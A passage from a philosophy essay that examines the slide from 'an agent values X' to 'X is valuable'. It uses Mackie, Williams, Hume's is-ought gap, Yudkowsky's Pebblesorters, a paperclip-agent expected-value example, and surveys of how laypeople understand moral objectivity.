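The philosopher J. L. Mackie opened his book *Ethics* (1977) by asserting that there are no objective values. But he also thought that many evaluations are objectively true. Judges at a diving championship or a flower show apply an agreed standard. If the standard is definite enough, there is a fact about how well a dive or a flower meets it, and a judge can get that fact wrong. Mackie thought that moral and aesthetic evaluations could be objective in the same way.

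According to Finlay (2008), in *The error in the error theory*, Mackie held that a thing is good if it satisfies requirements of the relevant kind, which are something like interests or wants. He denied that any value makes demands on people regardless of what they desire, prefer or choose. He thought that ordinary moral talk assumes such demands, which is why philosophers class him as an error theorist. Moberger (2017), in *Not Just Errors*, argues that Mackie found this assumption in much moral talk but not in all of it. On that reading, Mackie could call a theft wrong by an accepted moral standard and believe he was saying something true.

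Facts about whether an action is correct by some standard are easy to come by, because any standard produces them. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, mentions the wishes of a tyrant and a thieves' code as sources of merely arbitrary reasons. If the code requires equal shares, a thief who hides a ring from his partners has broken it, and a detective could prove that he did. It would be odd to conclude from this that anyone ought to follow the code.

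An action can also be judged by a standard the agent doesn't hold. If a diver entered the championship only to make his daughter laugh, a belly-flop may be his best choice, even though it loses him the title. Calling an action correct for an agent means judging it only by that agent's values.

### Paperclips and a cold night

Decision theorists make this exact with the agent's utility function. The expected value of an action a for an agent A is

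EV_A(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U_A(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if A does a, U_A(o) is the number that A's utility function assigns to o, and Σ means summing over all possible outcomes. The correct action for A is the one with the highest expected value.

Suppose there is enough electricity to run only one of three devices. The first is an unreliable machine with a 60% chance of making 100 paperclips and a 40% chance of making none. The second is a machine that is certain to make 50 paperclips. The third is a heater that would keep five people in a shelter warm for the night. For an agent that values only paperclips and assigns each a value of 1, the unreliable machine has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. The table compares this agent with one that values only people kept warm.

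| Option | Values only paperclips | Values only people kept warm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of 100 paperclips | 60 | 0 |
| 50 paperclips for certain | 50 | 0 |
| Heating the shelter | 0 | 5 |

Either agent can choose wrongly by its own values. If the paperclip agent picks the reliable machine because it overestimates how often the other one breaks down, it gives up ten paperclips on average. The reliable machine would be the correct choice if the other machine's chance of success were below 50%. The agent that values warmth would be wrong to run either machine. An onlooker could point out these mistakes without sharing either agent's values.

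An action can be correct in this sense and still turn out badly. If the paperclip agent runs the unreliable machine and it jams, the agent gets nothing when it could have had 50, but its choice was still correct given what it knew. False beliefs complicate this. In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. By the man's own estimate of the probabilities, he should add tonic and drink it. Williams thinks he has no reason to do so, although he would be acting rationally relative to his false belief. What is correct for the man therefore depends on whose information counts, and a speaker should say which she means. On either reading there is a fact about what is correct for him, but that fact doesn't settle whether gin is worth wanting.

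Knowing that an agent cares only about paperclips doesn't determine what is correct for it either, because it may care less about each extra one. If it valued a pile of paperclips at the square root of their number, the unreliable machine would have an expected value of 0.6 × √100 = 6 and the reliable one √50 ≈ 7.07, so the reliable machine would be the correct choice.

Units of utility are as arbitrary as units of reward, so the 5 in the table could just as well be 500. We therefore can't conclude that 60 outweighs 5, or use the table to rank one utility function above the other. Most people would run the heater, and would think that an agent that left five people in the cold for the sake of paperclips had terrible values. They are probably right, but to argue that, they need a premise about what people and paperclips are worth.

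Mackie accepted that people might value things in just the same way whether or not there are objective values. In a passage reproduced on *J. L. Mackie*, a page of quotations from him, he insists that a world with objective values would still differ from one without them, because only in the first would anything back up some of people's concerns.

### The Pebblesorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, makes a similar point in his story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). The Pebblesorters are an invented species who care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They think the only good reason to eat, mate or trade is to sort more pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but a reader can work it out. They approve of heaps of 23, 29 and 103 pebbles and are disgusted by heaps of 8, so a correct heap seems to be one with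 a prime number of pebbles.

The Pebblesorters make mistakes about which heaps are correct. A leader called Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, although 91 is 7 × 13, and his followers built many more before educated opinion turned against them centuries later. Two countries later fought a war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even the reluctant side agreed to stop building heaps of 1,957 for the time being. The argument was good because 19 × 103 is 1,957, though apparently nobody could have explained why it worked.

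It is a fact that a Pebblesorter who builds a heap of 8 has failed by Pebblesorter standards, because 8 is not prime. Whether prime heaps matter is another question, and most readers will think they don't. The story is useful because the Pebblesorters have so much of what people offer as evidence for objective morality. They argue about hard cases, give up old errors, and come to agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed. We should expect all this from any creatures that care about prime heaps and are slowly getting better at recognising them, whether or not prime heaps are worth building.

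Some Pebblesorter philosophers, whom the story calls Heap Relativists, make the opposite mistake. They take the disagreement over large heaps as proof that nothing makes a heap of 91 really incorrect. But if Pebblesorters value prime heaps, a heap of 91 is incorrect by their values, however much they disagree. The relativists would have a better case if they said only that no heap is worth building for its own sake.

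This assumes that the Pebblesorters value prime heaps. If they value whichever heaps feel right to them, Biko's heap of 91 was correct for Biko, and his descendants changed their values instead of correcting an error. A visitor watching them would have the same difficulty as the observer watching Ines.

The story also includes a hypothetical intelligent machine, built by Biko to make as many heaps of 91 as possible. The machine could work out that 91 is 7 × 13 and still have no reason, by its own utility function, to stop, though most Pebblesorters are sure it would soon see its mistake and switch to a more reasonable size, such as 101 or 103. Heaps of 91 are correct for the machine but incorrect for the Pebblesorters, even if both agree on the arithmetic.

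### One calculation with different answers

Users of the web forum LessWrong once argued about an imaginary machine for working out what people should do. The machine uses the same calculation for everybody, taking a person's values and circumstances and returning the action that best satisfies those values. One user thought this made the answers objective, even though different people would get different ones. Another objected that this misused "objective", and asked how there could be one truth that was different for everybody.

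The machine's defender compared its answers to people's heights. "She is six feet tall" is true of one woman and false of another, and nobody concludes that height is subjective. The reply was that a truth about a person doesn't threaten objectivity, but a claim about something else is not objective if it is "true for" one person and false for another.

Both sides are partly right. The claim that an action best satisfies her values is about her, and it is as objective as a claim about her height. The claim that the action is right is about the action, and the two claims would be equivalent only if doing right simply meant satisfying one's own values, which was what the two sides were arguing about.

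Almost every moral theory gives different people different answers, so that alone can't be the objection to the machine. If a child is drowning, a strong swimmer ought to dive in, and someone who can't swim ought to throw a rope. But those two people have the same aim and differ only in what they can do. The machine takes the aim itself as an input without checking it, so it would recommend hiding the rope to someone who wanted the child to drown.

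Another comment in the exchange helps explain why the two sides talked past each other. Its writer complained that the word "objective" mixes up whether value systems are measurable with whether they are universal or particular. There might be one measurable value system for everyone, a measurable one for each agent, or none that anyone could measure. The machine needs only a measurable value system for each agent, while the objector was asking for something universal.

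*Questions for Moral Realists*, a post by someone trying to work out whether he counts as a realist, makes a related distinction. It accepts that "murder is wrong" can refer to something real, such as the fact that murder fails to maximise happiness, but rejects the further claim that only one of the hundreds of possible moral standards is true.

Separating "measurable" from "universal" is an improvement, but it doesn't cover everything the objector wanted. A taste for sugar may be both measurable and universal without making sugar worth wanting.

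### When values conflict

Suppose that A's values favour killing B, and that B wants to live. A's utility function assigns 10 to B's death and 0 to B's survival, and B's assigns the reverse. If both consult the machine, it will recommend that A kill B and that B stop him, and neither calculation need contain an error.

"Killing B is best by A's values" and "killing B is worst by B's values" can both be true, just as the same wind can help one ship and hinder another. "A ought to kill B" and "A ought not to kill B" do contradict each other, at least if "ought" means the same in both, but neither follows from the machine's calculations.

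LessWrong users also disagreed about a case like this. One said that there was no contradiction and that such conflicts can simply occur. Another thought that morality is supposed to resolve conflicts between people, so at least one of the two must be wrong about what is moral. The first user is right that there is no contradiction. But most people who ask whether A may kill B want an answer that A, B and a passing policeman could all use, and facts about what is best by each man's values don't provide one.

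Such facts sometimes make it correct for A to spare B. Suppose that A's utility function assigns −30 to killing B and going to prison for it, and that the chance of prison is 50%. Killing B then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10, so sparing him is correct for A. If the chance of prison drops to 10%, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6, and killing B is correct for A. Yet few people would think that a lower chance of prison makes killing B more acceptable.

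Others can condemn A without claiming that he has misjudged his own interests. Finlay discusses Charles Manson, whose followers committed a series of murders in California in 1969. People who call Manson's crimes wrong don't withdraw the judgment when they learn that he had no moral concerns. Finlay thinks this is because they are judging by their own ends or standards, not his. They can agree that he acted wrongly without thinking that this has any rational authority for him, much as they can call an apple bad without thinking that its badness has authority for the apple. A moral realist would say that the crimes were wrong by more than his critics' standards, but neither the realist nor Finlay needs to show that they were incorrect for Manson.

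### Whether an agent has a reason to do what is correct for it

People often take "an action is correct for A" to mean that A has a reason to do it. But the rules of diving don't give a spectator any reason to jump into the pool. It is harder to deny that people have reasons to pursue what they themselves value. Mackie thought they do, and that the reason consists of a person's desires together with facts about what would satisfy them. Ridge argues that Mackie's assumptions about rationality allow him to treat some of these reasons as less arbitrary than those of a thieves' code.

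Williams distinguishes two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is false unless the action would serve some motive the person has. Williams counts desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as motives, but excludes desires that rest on false beliefs. On the external interpretation, the claim can be true whatever the person cares about. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant believed in external reasons, since he thought that knowing an action to be right is enough to give someone a reason to do it.

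Williams uses the example of Owen Wingrave, from Henry James's story, whose family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might still say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they wouldn't withdraw the claim if they learned that nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist.

Williams argues that they would be wrong, or at least unclear about what they meant. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason. He isn't motivated to enlist now, so he would first have to come to believe that he had the reason. A defender of external reasons needs Owen to reach this belief, and the new motive, by deliberating correctly, not just because his family's speeches have moved him. But Williams thinks deliberation must begin from motives the person already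 has. If Owen's existing motives could lead him rationally to the army, he had an internal reason all along, and if they couldn't, Williams sees no way for him to reach the new motive by reasoning.

A defender of external reasons will question whether deliberation has to begin from existing motives. Perhaps Owen could simply come to see that something was worth doing, and acquire the motive as a result. Williams allows that imagination can create new desires, and that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion. He thinks this vagueness is harmless to his view, but it makes it harder to be sure that reasoning could never take someone beyond the motives he started with.

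Even if Williams is right, it doesn't follow that anyone's values are good. Suppose that A could deliberate for years without finding anything in his motives that counted against killing B. On Williams's view, A has no reason to spare B. But Williams also thinks that we can sensibly call A cruel or selfish, or say that things would be a lot nicer if A had different motives. He just doesn't think we can accuse A of being irrational.

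The view that having an end is enough to create a reason faces a well-known difficulty. Suppose a man who has never wished anybody harm decides to poison his neighbour. If having an end gives you a reason to take the means to it, he now has a reason to buy arsenic that he didn't have before. It seems absurd that he could create such a reason just by adopting a vile aim. A defender of the view could reply that he has this reason but also has much stronger reasons not to act on it. But if all reasons come from a person's ends, and none of his other ends would suffer, there may be nothing to outweigh it.

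A common reply is that the "ought" connecting ends and means has wide scope. Compare two principles:

- If you have an end, you ought to take the necessary means to it.
- You ought to make it the case that, if you have an end, you take the necessary means to it.

On the narrow-scope principle, a man who intends to poison his neighbour ought to buy the arsenic. The wide-scope principle applies "ought" to the whole combination of having the end and taking the means. He violates it only if he keeps the plan and fails to take the steps it requires. He can comply either by buying the arsenic or by giving up the plan, so it doesn't follow that he ought to buy the arsenic.

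The wide-scope principle explains how a poisoner can be irrational for neglecting to buy poison without implying that he has any reason to buy it. But the principle also permits giving up good ends. A patient who wants to recover but can't face the medicine she needs could comply by ceasing to want to recover. Most of us think that she should keep her end and that the poisoner should give up his. To defend that view, we need to say something about which ends are worth having, which the wide-scope principle doesn't address.

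An agent's own values may not help with this. Suppose the paperclip agent could choose whether to keep caring about paperclips. The wide-scope principle would permit it to stop. But if it stopped, it would probably make fewer paperclips, so stopping would be a mistake by its present values.

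## How one claim gets taken for the other

The paperclip agent does best by its own values if it goes on caring about paperclips, but hardly anyone would conclude that paperclips are worth caring about. The same inference is more tempting when the agent is a person or a whole society and each step changes only a word or two:

1. It is an objective fact that A values X.
2. So X is, objectively, one of A's values.
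3. So X is an objective value.
4. So X is objectively valuable.

Line 2 only rewords line 1. Line 3 leaves out A. Line 4 replaces "value", which so far meant "something somebody values", with "valuable", which means "worth valuing". The conclusion is about X, but the only evidence was about A.

We can show that this reasoning is invalid without deciding what is valuable. A prefers B's death to B's survival, while B prefers the reverse. If we reasoned the same way from both preferences, we would conclude that B's death is objectively better than his survival and also objectively worse. Those conclusions can't both be true, so this reasoning can lead from a truth to a falsehood.

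People tend to make the argument by switching from one meaning of a word to another without noticing, and they rarely set it out in four lines.

### Four words that change meaning

A substitution test can expose the change in meaning. The reader replaces the word throughout the argument with a phrase that states what it meant in the premise, then checks whether the conclusion still seems to follow. The table gives four ambiguous sentences and the two ways to expand each.

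| Sentence | Claim about the agent | Claim that needs more argument |
|---|---|---|
| "The Pebblesorters' morality is objective." | The Pebblesorters approve of prime heaps, whatever observers think. | Prime heaps are worth building, whatever anyone thinks. |
| "Running the unreliable machine is correct." | It is the best option by the paperclip agent's values. | Whoever controls the electricity ought to run it. |
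| "Military service is one of the Wingraves' values." | The Wingraves prize military service. | Military service is worth prizing, and the Wingraves recognise this. |
| "Buying arsenic is rational." | It is an effective way for the poisoner to carry out his plan. | It is the right thing for him to do. |

Suppose a traveller comes home from the Pebblesorters and says that their morality is objective, so people on Earth ought to follow it. By "objective" he means that a visitor can find out which heaps the Pebblesorters approve of, but it doesn't follow from this that people on Earth ought to build prime heaps.

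People who call an action "correct" usually leave out a phrase saying which goals or values it is correct for. Putting the phrase back tests whether their argument holds. "Running the unreliable machine is correct for an agent that values only paperclips, so the shelter should go without heating" is plainly a bad argument. Leaving the phrase out is often harmless. A chess coach can call a move correct without adding "for someone who wants to win", because her pupils all want to win.

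The noun "values" can refer to what people prize or to what is worth prizing. Owen Wingrave's relatives might tell him that military service is one of the family's values and that a decent person respects values. The second claim sounds like a truism until we replace "values" with "things the family prizes". Owen could then reasonably ask why he should believe that a decent person respects whatever the family prizes.

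The man who plans to poison his neighbour might defend buying arsenic as rational. Replacing "rational" with "effective" removes any suggestion that he is right to buy it. "Ought" can be ambiguous in the same way. Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, gives the example "If Jill wants to do well in school, she ought to study", which may mean only that Jill can't do well without studying. In that sense, "the poisoner ought to buy arsenic" means that his plan requires arsenic, and his neighbour could agree without endorsing the plan.

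An argument that fails the test depended on an ambiguity, but its conclusion may still be true. Military service may be worth prizing for reasons the Wingraves have never mentioned.

### An argument about an acid attack

One LessWrong user wrote an imaginary dialogue about a confusion they often met. A philosopher says that morality is subjective because it depends on individual preferences. The user replies that preferences are facts about the world, which people can study objectively. The philosopher answers that preferences still differ, so studying them won't produce a universal morality. The user then asks whether it is surely wrong when a man in Cambodia throws acid in his wife's face. The philosopher says that we can't criticise other cultures, because morality is subjective.

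The user thought the philosopher had confused two meanings of "subjective": that people's moral preferences differ, and that nobody can make moral claims at all. This seems right. "People's moral preferences differ, so nobody may criticise the husband" is a poor argument, because its conclusion is itself a moral claim and the philosopher has supported it only with a fact about how preferences vary.

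But the user then made a similar mistake in the other direction by concluding that moral judgments about particular cases are objectively true or false. If preferences make such judgments true, we need to know whose preferences count. The attack may be right by the husband's preferences, though it is wrong by the user's. But if we go by the user's, "the attack was wrong" means only that it went against what the user prefers, and the husband could accept that without admitting he had done anything he shouldn't.

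The user also compared morality to healthcare, which depends on each patient's health but is still a science. Doctors prescribe different drugs to different patients, but they are trying to make all of them healthy. The husband and wife, by contrast, have opposed aims, and a science of preferences could describe both without choosing between them. Another user replied that one can make a science of anyone's subjective attributes, including "just" opinions. Polling is an example, and a well-conducted poll doesn't prove that the majority is right.

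This second user would have answered the question about the attack differently, saying that many people consider it wrong, that others consider it right, and that "we should act to stop it", but that nothing is simply wrong, including the attack. That position is consistent if "should" refers to what the speaker's own values favour, and it shows that someone can reject objective morality without tolerating acid attacks. The user also tried to make the strongest case for the philosopher's side, suggesting that it could be a call for humility towards people with different values, since most people in history have not shared ours. Humility may be wise, but the absence of objective values is no more a reason for humility than for contempt.

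### The same mistake in reverse

People who become convinced that no values are objectively correct sometimes conclude, also mistakenly, that there is no fact about what anyone values. Pölzler (2018), in *How to Measure Moral Realism*, explains error theory by comparing moral claims to astrological ones, which most reasonable people think are false. Even if astrology is false, there is a fact about whether a woman believes that Mars makes her short-tempered, and her sister may be wrong about it. Tisthammer similarly notes that the sentence "Sally believes that people ought to be kind" describes Sally, even if nobody could restate it without using "ought" or a similar word. An error theorist could accept that sentence while thinking that Sally's belief is false.

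The mistake can affect what people bother to find out. A political candidate either cares about the poor or doesn't, at least on a given account of what caring involves, and her record is evidence. But a voter who thinks that all values are subjective might see no point in asking whether she cares.

Others conclude that no statement about values can be mistaken. This is false of statements about what someone values, since anyone who thinks that Alonzo hates spinach is wrong. It doesn't follow for moral judgments either, because there are several ways to deny that moral truths are objective. Pölzler describes the main ones, and they differ greatly in how much room they leave for error:

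- Non-cognitivists think that moral judgments are neither true nor false, so nobody who makes one has made a factual mistake.
- Error theorists think that moral claims are all false, so everyone who sincerely makes one is mistaken.
- Individual subjectivists, in the version that Pölzler gives, think that an action is wrong if and only if the person judging it believes that it is. A sincere judgment of this kind is always true.
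- Cultural relativists appeal to the predominant belief in the judge's culture. The first person to condemn slavery in a society that mostly approved of it would then have been mistaken.
- Some philosophers appeal to what an ideal observer would approve of, in which case everyone alive could be mistaken.

So a person can reject objective moral truth and still think that moral mistakes are common, or even universal.

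### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs and then, without warning, tell readers what they ought to do. He wanted them to explain how claims about what ought to be could follow from claims about what is. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual slogan, "No-Ought-From-Is".

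According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, few passages in Hume have caused more controversy than the one about moving from "is" to "ought". The dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. But some interpreters think Hume meant only that people can't first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. They point out that he often draws moral conclusions from facts about how character traits affect observers' feelings. So it would be rash to cite him as having proved a law of logic. His request for an explanation of how "ought" follows from "is" is reasonable on either reading, though, and it applies to anyone who moves from "A values X" to "X is valuable".

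As a law of logic, the slogan is false. The logician Arthur Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, gave three counterexamples, which run roughly as follows:

- People in England commonly drink tea. So either they commonly drink tea, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- No man is over 20 feet tall. So no man over 20 feet tall ought to sit in an ordinary chair.
- Undertakers are church officers. So if church officers ought to be reverent, so ought undertakers.

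All three arguments are valid. In the first, "either P or Q" follows from P, whatever Q is. In the second, no man is that tall, so there is no man that tall who ought to sit anywhere. In the third, if undertakers are church officers, then whatever holds of all church officers holds of undertakers. Each conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks.

*Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (Singer, 2015) explains why these examples seem like tricks. Two people might agree that the English commonly drink tea but disagree about whether to shoot New Zealanders, and the conclusion of the tea argument won't help them settle their disagreement. Singer therefore restates the gap as the claim that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion, meaning one with substantive implications for what ought to be the case in the situations the premises describe.

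A sentence can contain the word "ought" without giving any moral guidance. Suppose an invented verb, "to flurg", means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. It follows that Lauren ought not to flurg when she is in front of children, but this doesn't tell her whether swearing counts as flurging. Similarly, "People ought to value what is valuable" doesn't tell anyone whether prime heaps are valuable.

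### Why the argument needs a bridge premise

Singer's proof of the restated gap treats a sentence as ruling out certain combinations of facts and moral standards. "People in England commonly drink tea" rules out some facts but no standards. The tea argument's conclusion rules out only combinations in which people in England don't commonly drink tea and the standard doesn't require shooting all New Zealanders. Anyone who accepts the premise has already rejected those combinations, so accepting the conclusion doesn't change which standards she can hold.

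The same is true of any valid argument whose premises are non-normative and consistent with each other. Its conclusion must hold in every combination the premises allow, so if the premises are compatible with every standard, someone who accepts them can also accept the conclusion without ruling out any standard.

The argument from valuing to being valuable is different because it isn't valid to begin with. There are four combinations to consider.

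| Do the Pebblesorters value prime heaps? | Are prime heaps worth valuing? | "They value prime heaps" | "Prime heaps are worth valuing" | "If they value prime heaps, prime heaps are worth valuing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | True |
| Yes | No | True | False | False |
| No | Yes | False | True | True |
| No | No | False | False | True |

In the second row, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The sentence in the last column rules out that row, so adding it as a premise makes the argument valid. The added sentence is a bridge premise, which takes an argument from "the agent values X" to "X is worth valuing".

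Singer's proof depends mainly on its definition of a non-normative sentence as one that rules out no standard. A philosopher might object that "the Pebblesorters value prime heaps" already rules out some standards, perhaps because anything creatures value is worth something. But she would then be making the bridge premise part of the sentence's meaning, and she would still have to defend it.

Magnus and Mandle (2017), in *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There*, argue that whether the gap exists has no single answer. People can adopt rules of inference that forbid moves from facts to oughts or rules that allow them, and the choice is practical. Even if so, a rule that lets people infer "X is valuable" from "A values X" needs as much defence as a premise linking the two would. Singer notes that a logic could even allow people to infer "Rachel ought to donate to charity" from "snow is white".

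A test devised by the philosopher G. E. Moore suggests that the bridge premise isn't true by definition. As Tisthammer explains it, a question is closed if the meanings of its words settle the answer, as in "I know he is a bachelor, but is he married?" Otherwise it is open. "The Pebblesorters value prime heaps, but are prime heaps valuable?" seems open, because someone could understand every word and still wonder. So "valuable" doesn't mean "valued by the Pebblesorters". The question seems just as open if we replace the Pebblesorters with most people or with the speaker.

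Moore's test can show that two terms differ in meaning, but such terms can still refer to the same thing. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, someone could have understood both terms and still wondered whether water was H₂O. Being valuable might likewise consist in being valued in some way, even though the words differ in meaning. But anyone who thinks so has to argue for it, just as chemists had to find out what water is made of.

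The simplest bridge premise is "Whatever A values is worth valuing." It makes the argument valid, but few people would accept it if A wants B dead. More plausible premises limit the claim to certain matters, such as harmless pleasures, or to what people would value if they were better informed. Some ethical theories defend premises of this kind. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) considers the premise that machines ought to have our values, and objects that people don't want all the values they observe in one another.

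### How people understand questions about moral objectivity

Psychologists have studied whether people without philosophical training think morality is objective. They usually describe two people who disagree about a moral claim and ask whether both could be correct. They count "both could be correct" as relativism and "at least one must be mistaken" as objectivism. Most participants give mixed answers. For example, many say both people could be correct about abortion but not about racial discrimination.

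These answers are informative only if participants think the two people hold different moral beliefs about the same thing. In 2008, Goodwin and Darley checked this by asking participants to explain a disagreement, and excluded 7 of 102 explanations as misreadings. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, recoded 100 of the explanations and judged that about 41% showed the intended reading, 44% did not, and 15% were unclear. One participant supposed that somebody who saw nothing wrong with robbing a bank must have had extreme circumstances in mind. That participant could think both people were correct without being a relativist, because the two people would be judging different robberies.

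Only one author did this coding, and he was arguing that the method is unreliable, so the 44% is a rough figure. Some explanations are also hard to classify. A participant who writes that the other person has misplaced their conscience might mean that the person has different moral beliefs or that they failed to apply beliefs the two share. Even so, a second coder would have to overturn most of the 44 judgments to bring the number back down to seven.

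Answers about non-moral facts give firmer evidence of misreading. In a study by James Beebe that Bush and Moss describe, 45% of American participants said that two people who disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday could both be correct. The figures in China, Poland and Ecuador were between 48% and 53%. Only 8% of the Americans said the same about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. Many of them probably took the Caesar question to be whether either person might be correct, and it is sensible to say yes to that when nobody knows the answer. This is more likely than nearly half of them thinking there is no objective truth about what Caesar drank.

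Children's explanations support this reading. Wainryb and colleagues asked children why two people could both be right about something they couldn't find out, such as why a dog hadn't eaten its food. According to Bush and Moss, 28% of five-year-olds, 41% of seven-year-olds and 66% of nine-year-olds gave reasons that the researchers classed as uncertainty.

Some researchers have instead asked people directly whether a moral question has an objectively true answer. To find out how people understand such questions, Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults what it means to say that moral truth is objective. They wanted to see how many would mention independence from what people think. After discussing the answers, one coder thought that three had done so and the other thought that none had. Twenty-three participants, about 40%, gave something closer to the opposite meaning, such as that moral truth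 is objective because everyone has different views about it. Others said that it means being unbiased, which is a legitimate use of the word.

One participant wrote that it means morality is "a fact, not an opinion". The first author initially accepted this answer, but the paper questions it because relativists also think some moral claims state facts. The answer's ambiguity is close to the confusion between what people value and what is valuable. Someone who calls morality a fact may mean that murder is wrong whatever anyone thinks, or only that her society condemns murder.

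Questionnaires have the same problem. One includes the statement "What is moral varies on the basis of context and society." A participant would get the same score whether she agreed because different societies hold different moral beliefs, which is plainly true, or because she thinks what is actually right varies with those beliefs.

### Teaching people the distinctions first

One remedy is to explain the question before asking it. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, taught participants the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality. They tested participants' understanding and repeated the explanation to those who made mistakes. They then asked about morality in several ways, including which theory seemed right, whether morality was more like science or personal taste, and who was right in various disagreements. The options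 covered realism, relativism, subjectivism, error theory and non-cognitivism.

The researchers surveyed 172 people and excluded 55 for reasons such as failing attention checks, rushing, or copying explanations from Wikipedia. Of the remaining 117, 97% answered a question about the basic distinction correctly on the first attempt. But when they had to apply it to 14 sample sentences, only 69% of the participants recruited online and 35% of the students classified every sentence correctly on the first attempt.

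About 77% of answers to general questions were anti-realist, as were 88% or 89% of answers about particular issues (the paper gives both figures). Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist and none was consistently realist.

Pölzler and Wright attribute much of the difference from earlier findings to better questions. If two people from the same culture disagree, a cultural relativist will say that one of them is mistaken, because only one can agree with the culture's predominant view. Earlier researchers would have counted that answer as realist. When Pölzler and Wright scored their own data that way, the share of realist answers about particular disagreements rose from 11% to 40%.

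Their results have weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. Excluding a third of the sample may have left unusually careful participants. Their explanations may also have changed people's views, so the answers may not reflect what people thought beforehand. And most questions had more anti-realist options than realist ones. When participants chose between theories, four of the six options were anti-realist, so random choice would have produced about 67% anti-realist answers. The actual figure was 68%. Participants weren't simply guessing, since 30% chose non-cognitivism and only 4% chose error theory, but the extra options could have raised the total. The general question about disagreement has the same problem, since 86% of answers were anti-realist but random choice would have produced at least 75%.

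More recent work suggests that people may also use these answers to show what sort of person they are. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, found that participants saw relativists as more tolerant, more empathic and of better moral character than objectivists, but saw objectivists as more morally serious. Participants also gave different answers when asked to respond in the way that would most impress someone who agreed, or disagreed, with them. But merely telling them that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so it is unclear how much concern for reputation affects ordinary answers.

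Moss and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Sarkissian and colleagues that asked about disagreements with members of a warrior tribe and with aliens who value only making pentagonal shapes. People gave more relativist answers about these disagreements than about disagreements with members of their own culture. Later work by Sousa and colleagues suggested that participants assumed the distant people didn't fully understand the acts in question, so the answers may not show that people think pentagons really are worth making if you are that kind of alien.

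All this is good evidence that people often misread questions about moral objectivity, but it doesn't show how often they infer that something is valuable from the fact that someone values it. A participant who thinks that nobody knows what Caesar drank has misread the question without making that inference. To measure how common the inference is, researchers could describe a species that values prime heaps, check that participants accept this as a fact, and then ask whether it follows that prime heaps are worth building.

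## Theories on which an agent's values settle what is valuable

The Pebblesorters value prime heaps, but inferring from this that prime heaps are worth building requires a further premise. Some philosophers think they have one, namely that a thing is valuable because somebody values it, or would value it under the right conditions. We would need to argue against that view before dismissing the inference as a confusion.

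These philosophers disagree about whose values count and how much a person's present values need correcting before they count. Their answers determine whom the conclusion applies to.

### Attitudes and agreements

On the simplest theory, subjectivism, "this is right" means "I approve of this". When Alonzo says that murder is wrong, his disapproval makes the sentence true, and a psychologist could check whether he disapproves.

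One objection to simple subjectivism is that it makes Alonzo infallible about his basic values. He can misread his own feelings, but if he really does disapprove of murder, he can't be mistaken in thinking it wrong. The same holds for a hired killer who feels no disapproval and thinks murder is fine. Yet people sometimes doubt whether their attitudes are correct, even when they are sure they have them. A father who grew up approving of caning may know that he approves of it and still wonder whether it is wrong, though if simple subjectivism is true, his approval settles the question.

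A subjectivist can reply that the father has conflicting attitudes, since he also hates to see children in pain. That is often true of people with such doubts, but the reply doesn't apply to the killer, who has none. The subjectivist can add that Alonzo and the killer disagree in that they want incompatible things, like two passengers who disagree about opening a window. This explains why they argue, but not why Alonzo thinks the killer has got something wrong.

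Gilbert Harman, who began defending moral relativism in the 1970s, appealed to agreements instead of individual attitudes. He thought claims about what someone morally ought to do are true or false only relative to an implicit agreement, in which people intend to act in certain ways on the understanding that others intend the same. On this view, we learn what members of a group ought to do by finding out what they have implicitly agreed to. Harman argued that this explains why most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but a strict duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and weak, so the rich and strong wouldn't agree to it.

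Harman accepted an uncomfortable consequence of his theory for people outside the agreement. If Hitler shared none of the relevant intentions, we can't properly say that he ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews. Harman replied that we can still call Hitler evil, and that "Hitler ought not to have done it" sounds oddly weak. But that sentence could still be true, and it may sound weak because it understates the crime so badly.

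### What someone would want with full information

People often want things only because they don't know enough. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) corrects for this in his account of what is good for someone. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse.

Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons faultlessly from ends to means. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, not on what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus doesn't want more information for himself, for example, because he has it all. He would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Another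 traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but happens to want clear fluids. He drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless no matter how sure he is that he needs milk.

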